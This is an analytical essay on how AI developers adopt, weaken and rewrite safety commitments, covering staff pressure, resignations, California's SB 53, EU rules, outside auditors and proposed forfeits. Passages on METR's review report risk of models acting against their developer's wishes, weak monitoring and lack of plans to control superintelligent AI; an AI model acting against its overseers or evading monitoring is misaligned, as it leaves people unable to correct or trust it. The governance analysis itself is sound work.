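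After the classifiers were built, engineers had to fit them into the systems that serve customers, keep them cheap to run, and update them as those systems changed. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who should get an exemption, and checked that partners offering Claude on their own platforms ran the same protections. These people had different managers and did not all agree about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without a shared goal, some would have worked on the problem and others would not, leaving the protections weak.

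The policy also gave the Responsible Scaling Officer a reason to ask questions across the company. The officer met regularly with people in many departments and heard about decisions that might weaken the protections. Karnofsky, who reported to the officer, advised teams on what they had to do.

Anthropic also wanted a report explaining to its board and the public why it believed it had met the standard. To write it, staff had to gather information from across the company, which Karnofsky says gave them a much better idea of where the protections were weakest. Having to explain changes in later updates then discouraged them from loosening the safeguards.

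### Where the pressure distorted the work

The other part of ASL-3 was security against the theft of model weights. Karnofsky thinks the policy helped by pushing Anthropic to build up its security capacity faster. It also led to a large effort to limit how quickly data can leave the company's systems, so that a thief would struggle to copy a file as large as the model weights. He considers that effort a reasonable bet but is less sure it deserved so much attention.

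Staff disagreed about what the security standard required. Some thought that a technically skilled employee with authorised access to the weights should be unable to steal them, while others thought the standard did not cover such people. Karnofsky considers the stricter goal unrealistic in the time available, and thinks Anthropic probably met the easier one even without the limits on data. Anthropic resolved the disagreement in version 2.2 of the policy, which excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard and took effect on 14 May 2025, about a week before the company activated the protections.

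The next level, ASL-4, did not create the same urgency. As Karnofsky describes it, staff could try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope the requirements would not apply for a while. The goal was distant and nearly impossible to meet, so it gave them little help in deciding what to do next.

Karnofsky has a stake in how the change is judged, since he led the rewrite that dropped the pause commitment. He is also the brother-in-law of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to a *New Yorker* profile of OpenAI's Sam Altman that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. No outsider appears to have checked his account against the company's internal records. He concedes that people inside Anthropic have debated whether the new Roadmap will push them as hard as the old commitments did.

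Even if his account is accurate, his successful example is one where the leadership supported the goal. An engineer could point to the policy when a colleague wanted to cut a corner. If the leaders had wanted to cut the same corner, the engineer would have had much less to point to.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems smarter than humans, and publicly promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never got anything close to this, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. The team received far less in the company's quarterly budgets, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for more between budgets.

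The *New Yorker* later reported that the team got only 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, according to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. One researcher said that most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. When Jan Leike, who led the team with cofounder Ilya Sutskever, complained to the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, she told him to stop pressing and said the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI denies that it was saving better hardware for profitable work.

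OpenAI promised the team 20% but did not explain how it would calculate that share. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Under the last option, OpenAI could have given the team very little at first and still claimed to be on schedule. But OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, before the end of the first year, so it never had to provide the rest.

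The team also had no equivalent of Anthropic's officer. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to win arguments about computing power, and he stopped working at the company after a boardroom fight in November 2023. The leaders nominally backed the public promise to the team, but the team did not get its resources when the leaders preferred to use them elsewhere.

Leike told the *New Yorker* that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool". If he is right, OpenAI got much of the benefit of the pledge just by making it. Researchers who stayed because of it could leave once they realised OpenAI was not keeping it, but they could not get back the months they had already worked.

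### What a new recruit could have known

After Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh asked when the company had decided the commitment was not firm, and whether it had told all its staff. Drake Thomas of Anthropic replied that there had probably never been a single moment when the company decided this, in an exchange that Mowshowitz reprinted. Thomas said that no version of the policy had explained very clearly what a "commitment" was in a document the company expected to amend, and that staff had no secret version that settled the question. He said they went by what the authors had intended, how the company had handled earlier cases, and what seemed a reasonable way to reduce risk.

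Thomas did say he knew of early discussion of something like the new approach that was widely accessible to staff in January 2025. Even more staff, he said, could see drafts similar to the final policy for at least three months before it came out in February 2026. Mowshowitz confirmed that the board had approved the changes only "very recently".

This timing put new recruits at a disadvantage. Version 2.2, published four months after that early discussion, still opened with the old commitment. Someone considering a job offer that summer would have read it, while their interviewers may already have seen proposals to replace it. Anthropic had not yet decided, and no company announces every idea it discusses, but the candidate had to make a major decision with less information than their interviewers.

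Candidates who asked about the commitment would have got different answers from different employees. Thomas says he had for some time been fairly open that he thought a unilateral pause was unlikely. Other employees told Oliver Habryka that they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from government-backed hackers. Evan Hubinger predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would at some point force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on this, and by April 2026 the market probability was about 0%.

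Thomas accepted that the policy had helped with recruitment, but thought a looser impression that Anthropic would not push AI capabilities forward had mattered significantly more. Habryka doubts that the most senior employees were deceived, because they had helped write the policy. Newer and more junior staff were more likely to have taken the text at face value.

According to the *New Yorker*, programmers took significant pay cuts to join OpenAI after Altman told recruits that it would remain a pure nonprofit. The nonprofit now owns about 26% of a for-profit company. Suppose a programmer would accept $100,000 a year less to work somewhere that was certain to keep such a promise. If the promise has only an even chance of being kept, a pay cut of more than $50,000 is too much.

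Employees can judge what a company is doing now better than what it will do later. A researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team could see within months that the promised computing power was not arriving, but the public learned of it only after the team had collapsed. Before joining, a candidate could ask who is responsible for a commitment, how the company measures it, and whether the team got what it asked for last quarter. The candidate would learn more about the company's priorities from the answers than from the wording of the policy, though a new budget or manager could change those priorities.

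### What staff can threaten

Threats to resign have worked before. In OpenAI's early years, executives discussed raising money by playing the world's governments against one another, according to the *New Yorker*. They dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. A former employee named Hedley said the risk of losing staff always seemed to weigh more with Altman than the risk of a war between great powers. (Greg Brockman, another cofounder, says he was not serious about the plan.)

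Employees can also do a company lasting damage by leaving together. When OpenAI was negotiating a deal with Microsoft in 2019, Amodei, who then worked there, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. His top demand was to protect a clause in OpenAI's charter that committed it to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building human-level AI and help it instead. Altman agreed, but Amodei later found that the deal let Microsoft block any merger. Amodei thought this betrayed most of the charter. The next year, he and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic. They had other disagreements with Altman too, and their departure did not restore the clause. But if the charter was one of their reasons for leaving, weakening it helped create one of OpenAI's strongest competitors.

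But employees who own shares lose money, sometimes a lot, if they hurt the company. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Anthropic's stock-market listing could value it at nearly $2 trillion. At that valuation, even 0.001% of the company would be worth about $20 million. Employees who have sold their shares can better afford to resign, so this deterrent may weaken after a listing.

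Kahn reported that departing OpenAI employees once had to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, or lose shares they had already earned. They could not acknowledge that the clause existed. When this came out in May 2024, Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was fixing its paperwork. But a clause like this can keep people quiet even if it is never enforced. The people who told Kahn about the broken computing pledge would speak only anonymously, because they feared losing their jobs, their shares or both.

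Resignations in protest also reduce the share of remaining staff who would object. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 safety researchers would oppose weakening a promise. If 20 of them resign, opponents fall from 40% of the group to 25%. If the company replaces them with people who accept the new policy, the share drops to 20%. Leike ended his resignation posts by telling OpenAI's remaining staff that he was counting on them to change its culture, as Goldman (2024) reported. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more researchers who had left, including cofounder John Schulman.

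### When the staff revolted

OpenAI's employees used their power most forcefully in November 2023, but not to enforce a safety commitment. The board of the nonprofit that controlled the company had dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. He was back within days, and Sutskever and several other directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

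The board had explained itself poorly, and many of the staff no doubt believed they were saving the company from a reckless decision. They also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. But one reason for Altman's dismissal was safety. Sutskever had concluded that Altman's alleged pattern of deception made OpenAI a poor place to create safe AI. The staff forced out directors who had been willing to overrule the chief executive.

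Five of Kahn's sources said the Superalignment team found it even harder to get computing power after the revolt, though another said the problem had existed from the start. So employees had enough leverage to reverse the board's firing of Altman within a week, but OpenAI still didn't keep its promise of computing power to its safety researchers. Almost all employees wanted Altman back, while only about 25 worked on the Superalignment team.

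### Protests in 2026

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers publicly left both OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026. They left about a week before Anthropic published its rewrite. Drafts had been circulating inside the company, so someone could have resigned over the change before it was public, but nobody appears to have publicly given that reason.

Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July as the company merged safety with research under a new vice-president. A reorganisation like this can affect how a company applies its commitments even if their wording stays the same. It might give safety staff more say in research decisions or make them answer to people with other priorities.

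The resignation that attracted the most attention came in early September, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. He said that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) mentioned the abandoned pause pledge, but not as Coxon's reason for leaving. He had joined Anthropic only that year, possibly after the pledge was dropped.

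Coxon left the industry. Researchers unhappy with one developer have often been able to move to a more careful one, which hurts the first company and helps its rival. The threat of such a move puts less pressure on companies if researchers believe, as Coxon did, that no company is acting responsibly.

Two senior employees publicly backed some of what Coxon said. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligent AI under control, and Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. This suggests that staff at Anthropic can speak fairly freely about the dangers, but neither is reported to have asked the company to restore its commitment to pause. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a surge of public attention to AI risk after Coxon's post, and calls from the companies' chief executives for a slowdown. His resignation seems to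 have influenced the wider debate more than it did Anthropic's policy.

In the largest collective action of the year, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government, rather than their employers, to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI research. Their July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), described the pressure on each company not to slow down alone, but did not ask any company to keep or restore a promise. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, who had defended the decision to drop the pause commitment. *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) also noted that senior executives at competing companies had signed. Schulman added a comment that he would like the companies to start designing tools for slowing research voluntarily, before the government got involved.

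A letter that executives are happy to sign puts little pressure on them, but the letter may still have helped people who wanted more caution. Nolan linked OpenAI's and Anthropic's steps to pause some training partly to growing concern of this kind, though the summer's hacking incidents gave both companies a more immediate reason.

### Reporting a breach

California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or an appropriate person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law itself. Because the law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, breaking a framework can count as a violation.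 These developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Other employees in California have more general protection when they report that their employer has broken a law.

Employees need reasonable cause for their belief, but they don't have to prove that they are right. This helps when a framework is ambiguous. A safety researcher at OpenAI who thought that releasing GPT-5.3-Codex broke the Preparedness Framework could have reported it even though the company read the text differently. But the protection is for reports to the authorities or within the company, so it would probably not cover a public post like Coxon's.

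It also offers little help when a company rewrites its framework. Suppose a framework requires a developer to stop training until certain security measures are ready, and an engineer on the safety team learns that the leaders intend to continue anyway. The engineer can report a breach if the company does this under the existing text, but if the leaders first publish a new framework without the requirement, the company has followed its framework. Changing the rule to avoid a delay is not illegal, even if the engineer knows that was the reason.

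The engineer might still be able to report the company's explanation for the change if it was materially misleading, since the law forbids false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The training itself might also be dangerous enough to report, regardless of what the framework allows. But that danger can be very hard to establish, even from inside the company, as Anthropic's inconclusive tests for biological risk showed.

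## What can regulators rely on when the company writes and rewrites the rules?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gives officials a few rules they can enforce when an engineer reports a company to the state. It legally requires a company to follow its safety framework, but the company still writes the framework and can change it.

### What California requires

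Most of the duties apply to a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has used, or plans to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and that had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Under the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, such a company must:

1. Write and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of using its models internally.
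2. Follow that framework.
3. Review the framework at least once a year. If the company makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.
4. Publish a report by the time it releases a new model, summarising its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part.
5. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.
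6. Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it is following its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

The company has to describe how it sets its thresholds, but it can set them wherever it likes. No official has to approve the framework, and the statute gives nobody the power to block a model.

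A company that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so it took in $1 million about every eight minutes. The fine alone will not make a company give up a profitable launch. A lawsuit by the attorney general could hurt the company more, since it might expose internal documents and would be hard to dismiss as the opinion of a few critics.

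### Weakened on Monday, compliant on Tuesday

Suppose a company's framework promises four weeks of outside testing before every release, but the company has a new model ready and does not want to wait. It changes "will commission outside testing" to "may commission outside testing". It posts the new text on Monday, saying that its own tests have become just as informative, and releases the model on Tuesday.

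The company has followed its framework, because the framework no longer requires the tests. It has also published the change and given a reason. It must disclose in its report on the model that outsiders were not involved, but it doesn't have to involve them. The table shows how the result would differ if the company had acted differently.

| What the company does | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|
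| Releases the model without the tests and leaves the framework alone | Violation |
| Rewrites the framework, publishes its reasons and then releases the model | No violation, unless its explanation is materially misleading |
| Makes the same change but publishes no reasons within 30 days | Violation, if the change is material |
| Releases the model and falsely claims that outsiders tested it | Violation, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith |

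So the law makes it riskier for a company to break a promise than to rewrite it. The company may not even have to publish the change before the launch, because the 30-day deadline for publishing appears to run from the date of the change.

The attorney general could challenge the company's explanation. If emails showed that the leaders thought the outside tests were valuable but dropped them to save a month, the published reason might count as a misleading statement about how the company manages risk. But people often have several reasons for a decision, and a company that sincerely believed the one it published could rely on the good-faith exception.

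The statute does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out. Google DeepMind's removal of "e.g. 2x" from a threshold could change when the threshold applies, but a company might argue that such an edit is too small to be a material change to the whole framework.

Zhu argues that California and the European Union ask for the wrong thing, because they require companies to explain why they changed a framework but not to list every change. A company can therefore explain its reasons sincerely and still leave readers unaware of some of the edits. Zhu would also require companies to list each change. Zhu found that undisclosed changes had not become less common after California's SB 53 took effect.

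The duty to give reasons should still help when a company gives none. For example, xAI removed its numerical limit on lying in June 2026 without explanation. If that was a material modification to the framework xAI uses for SB 53, the company owed the public a justification by July.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that rewrote its framework and gave its reasons would probably be treated much the same in both states.

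European law gives regulators more to rely on. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories have to maintain a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office each update, with a changelog that explains how and why they changed it. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the Act's duties also apply to companies that have not signed.

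In the Monday example, the AI Office would receive the new text and could ask whether the remaining safeguards were still good enough. The company could not defend itself just by saying it had followed its own framework, because it cannot edit its duty to reduce the risk. The European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. It can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. The strength of this duty depends largely on how strictly the Commission interprets words like "acceptable". As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any such fine.

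### One document for the law and another for the public

Anthropic has divided its commitments between the Frontier Compliance Framework it published for SB 53 in December 2025 and its more ambitious Responsible Scaling Policy. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with the law. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control of an AI system. In announcing it, Anthropic praised the law for giving developers flexibility in implementing their safety measures.

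Nathan Calvin, of the AI policy group Encode, called the compliance framework a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses its models internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints an exchange in which Dario Amodei replied to Calvin's criticisms. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei said the separate framework was necessary for flexibility. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

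Companies would make fewer ambitious promises if each one could lead to a lawsuit, so a separate voluntary policy lets them aim higher. But the promises regulators most want to enforce may then be in the voluntary policy, which they can't enforce. A company that followed its compliance framework exactly could miss a deadline in its voluntary policy without any liability to the state.

The separation may not be as complete as Anthropic would like. SB 53 defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which fits the Responsible Scaling Policy fairly well. The attorney general could argue that the policy is also a framework under the law, although the statute refers to "a" framework and Anthropic would say it has chosen which one. The ban on misleading statements more clearly applies to both documents. It covers anything a developer says about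 how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever the statement appears, so Anthropic can't avoid it by moving a claim from one document to the other.

### Enforcement so far

California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a public case under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. At least one dispute could have led to a case, the one over whether OpenAI broke its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. A court could have settled it, but only after the release.

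The lack of cases could mean that companies are complying, or that officials are still investigating or have other priorities. From 2027 the state will publish annual reports on safety incidents and on what employees have reported, but it must anonymise and aggregate the figures, so readers may not learn which company they concern. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere, so even one early case could matter a good deal.

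A company cannot rewrite a statute as it can its own policy, but it can lobby for a different one. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which leaked in October 2026, would have overridden some state AI laws. Safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Congress would still have to pass such a bill, which is much harder than getting approval from a company's own board.

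### Suing over a broken promise

Federal law banned unfair and deceptive business practices long before SB 53. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that ban, brought a case against Gateway Learning, the seller of a reading course. Gateway had promised not to share its customers' personal information. It then rented the information to marketers, rewrote its privacy policy to allow this, and applied the new policy to data it already had. The agency treated the retroactive change as unfair, and Gateway settled.

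The Gateway case resembles the problem with safety frameworks because Gateway tried to escape a promise by editing it. But its customers had handed over their data while the old promise was in force, so the agency could identify particular people and what they had given up. A pause commitment is made to everyone, and a customer who paid for access to a model and got it would struggle to show what they lost when the company decided not to pause.

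A statement about the future is also harder to sue over than a statement of fact. If a company claims it tested a model last week, a court can find out whether it did. An announcement that the company will pause, if it later doesn't, was a lie only if its leaders did not mean it at the time. Anthropic kept its pause commitment for over two years and put a great deal of work into the safeguards the policy required, which suggests its leaders meant it. The company had also told readers it would update the policy.

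Investors face similar obstacles. They can sue over materially misleading statements, but courts tend to treat general promises of good behaviour as aspirations. When Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned after breaching the company's code of ethics, shareholders sued, claiming the code had misled them. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017, partly because such a code expresses what a company hopes its staff will do. A lawsuit over a specific safety promise might have a better chance, but shareholders would still have to show that they lost money because of the promise. If the share price rose when a company dropped a pause commitment, as BP's did on the day it weakened its climate target, they would have little to claim.

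Clear warnings protect a company further. Anthropic has told investors that it may rewrite its scaling policy, and Nolan reported that the company also warned them of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Someone who bought shares after reading these warnings could hardly complain later that the policy had changed. Since lawyers write them with lawsuits in mind, a regulator may learn more about how firmly a company holds to a promise from a prospectus than from a blog post.

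The lawsuits filed so far mostly avoid these difficulties because they don't rely on promises. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, which alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer-fraud law. Claims Journal reported that Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. The nonprofits want a court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models, citing California's law against unfair business practices and company leaders' own warnings about the danger.

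The nonprofits' case, only three weeks old in early December, is ambitious and does not depend on whether anyone broke a framework. If the plaintiffs won, companies would face a limit they could not rewrite. We would learn little from a loss about whether a more modest claim over a false statement could succeed.

### A promise to the president

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a less formal set of commitments with President Trump. According to Duball, they agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, bring in independent assessors, and have an independent board committee review reports on their internal controls. The government announced no way to enforce the commitments. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and when he listed agencies that could deal with bad actors, he left out the Federal Trade Commission.

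The promises then became more specific. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

These deadlines are useful because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. They are also easy to meet, since a company can hire an auditor for a narrow assignment. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have little to audit against except the companies' own rules.

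The president could still put pressure on a company that backed out of the accord or ignored it. His administration showed in February that it was willing to punish Anthropic in a dispute over military use. But it could lose interest, and nobody outside the government could make it act. A regulator can reasonably expect the companies to hire auditors on time, but the agreement gives much less reason to expect them to hold back a model if an auditor is unhappy with it.

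### What can an auditor certify?

An auditor normally compares what a company did with a fixed standard. For AI, the standard can change between audits, and it was often imprecise to begin with. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "auditing" is premature, because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly confirm or refute.

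METR's October review of Anthropic's August Risk Report shows what outside review can do now. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against the company's wishes. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

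That is a judgement about an argument, not a certificate that Anthropic followed its policy. It also applies only to the models Anthropic had in July. If the risk was low mainly because those models had limited ability, the conclusion could stop being true after the next big improvement, even if Anthropic kept every safeguard.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted their review or stopped them from publishing it, but it did neither, and they made only minor changes in response to its comments. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review therefore helped outsiders see that the published report was too flattering, which they could not have learned from the report itself.

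METR had much better access for its next assessment, but it disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that the details could help rival developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and list what it had to leave out. The public therefore knows where evidence is missing, but has to trust METR's judgement.

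Results are harder to compare when the company changes its definitions. In its August report, Anthropic listed revised thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons, as well as changes to how reviews work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could publish its disagreement, but Anthropic decides under its own policy whether a model has crossed a threshold.

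If a company can redefine a threshold, an audit may not show that the company has passed the original one. Suppose a threshold applies once AI doubles the speed of research. In March an auditor estimates that AI has made research 1.8 times as fast. In June the company raises the threshold to 3, and in September the auditor's estimate is 2.4. Both audits would find the company below its threshold, although 2.4 exceeds the original threshold of 2. The auditor could show this by also reporting the September result against the March definition, which would take little extra work.

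The assurance an outside auditor gives also depends on who can dismiss it. When Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to Anthropic, and that the company could take away any authority it has. The last objection is the strongest, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

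An auditor without authority can still make a company's reports more accurate. METR (2026) updated its review of Anthropic's previous Risk Report to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make in the public version. Persuading a company to delay a model is harder. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026) that outside testers also need agreed ways to measure safety and rules that force companies to fix what the testers find.

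Legislators could at least stop companies from dismissing their auditors. According to another California State Assembly analysis, an early draft of SB 53 included audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the industry time to train auditors. The final law only requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that OpenAI supports, would place evaluators inside the leading developers. A Massachusetts proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, and The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the proposal has divided the industry. Such laws would guarantee outside evaluation, but if companies still wrote their own standards, the evaluators could report that a standard had been weakened but not prevent it.

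### Giving up some of the power to rewrite

A company could bind itself more tightly without waiting for a law or freezing its framework. It can make certain changes slower or more expensive, or give someone else a say in them.

The mildest option is for the company to publish a proposed change before adopting it. If the public had seen drafts of the February 2026 rewrite as early as Anthropic's staff did, job candidates and officials would have known by November 2025 that the pause commitment might be dropped. Critics probably would not have saved it, since Anthropic had already thought hard about dropping it, but they could have improved the text, as readers' questions did in April. Giving notice would reduce the company's flexibility only slightly, as long as it could still tighten safeguards immediately in an emergency.

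A longer wait before a change takes effect would have made more difference. If Anthropic had promised in 2023 that any weakening of its policy would take effect only after a year, the old pause commitment would have stayed in force until February 2027. It would still have applied when Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold for speeding up AI research. A six-month wait would have ended in August 2026, before that announcement.

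The company could still announce changes a year before it expected to need them. But it would have to decide before it knew which model the change would affect or how close its rivals were, so it would be less able to tailor the rule to a particular launch.

A fixed waiting period can also keep a bad rule in place. OpenAI had a rule to halt until it had specified a Critical standard. If every new standard had to wait a year to take effect, that rule might have stopped work on Astra for a year, even if OpenAI had written an excellent standard in August. A company that wanted a long delay would therefore need an outsider who could approve urgent exceptions.

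Requiring outside approval could also, by itself, keep a company from changing its rules at will. Anthropic's board already has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it is hard to know whether the Trust would have blocked the February rewrite if it had had the power to. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

When Anthropic rewrote its policy, an independent body with a veto might have let it drop security requirements it could not meet but made it keep its promise to write an "affirmative case". According to GovAI, the old policy committed Anthropic to explain in this document how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, once its models could do the work of a junior researcher. The new policy only recommends something similar to the whole industry. Under such a veto, Anthropic would have had to share confidential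 plans, wait for a decision and accept that the body might sometimes be wrong.

Requirements for notice, delay or approval work better if they apply only to changes that weaken a commitment, so that a company can strengthen its safeguards immediately. Somebody then has to decide which changes weaken a commitment. The February rewrite added regular Risk Reports but removed the promise to pause, and Anthropic could have presented it as an improvement overall. A cautious solution, following Zhu, would be to count any change that partly strengthens and partly weakens a commitment as a weakening.

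Finally, a company could put up money that it would lose by dropping a promise. In the earlier example, a company stood to gain 50 by breaking its word and expected to lose only 36 in trust. A forfeit of 15 would bring the total loss to 51, so the company would keep its promise. This works even if the public is not paying attention, as long as someone reliable decides when the money is due.

The forfeit would have to be very large to make a leading developer pause, but that may be feasible. Mowshowitz mentions that Anthropic recently contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. If the company lists on the stock market at nearly $2 trillion, that stake would be worth almost $100 billion. A company could pledge a much smaller stake and still stand to lose more than it would from any fine under SB 53.

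A forfeit that size would make it expensive to correct an honest mistake. It would also give the company a strong reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, which was already a problem at Anthropic when only its reputation and schedule were at stake. Someone other than the company would therefore have to judge whether the money was due. The company also could not be allowed to cancel the arrangement, or to pay someone a modest sum to cancel it, as the seller in Schelling's example did to free the buyer from his bet.
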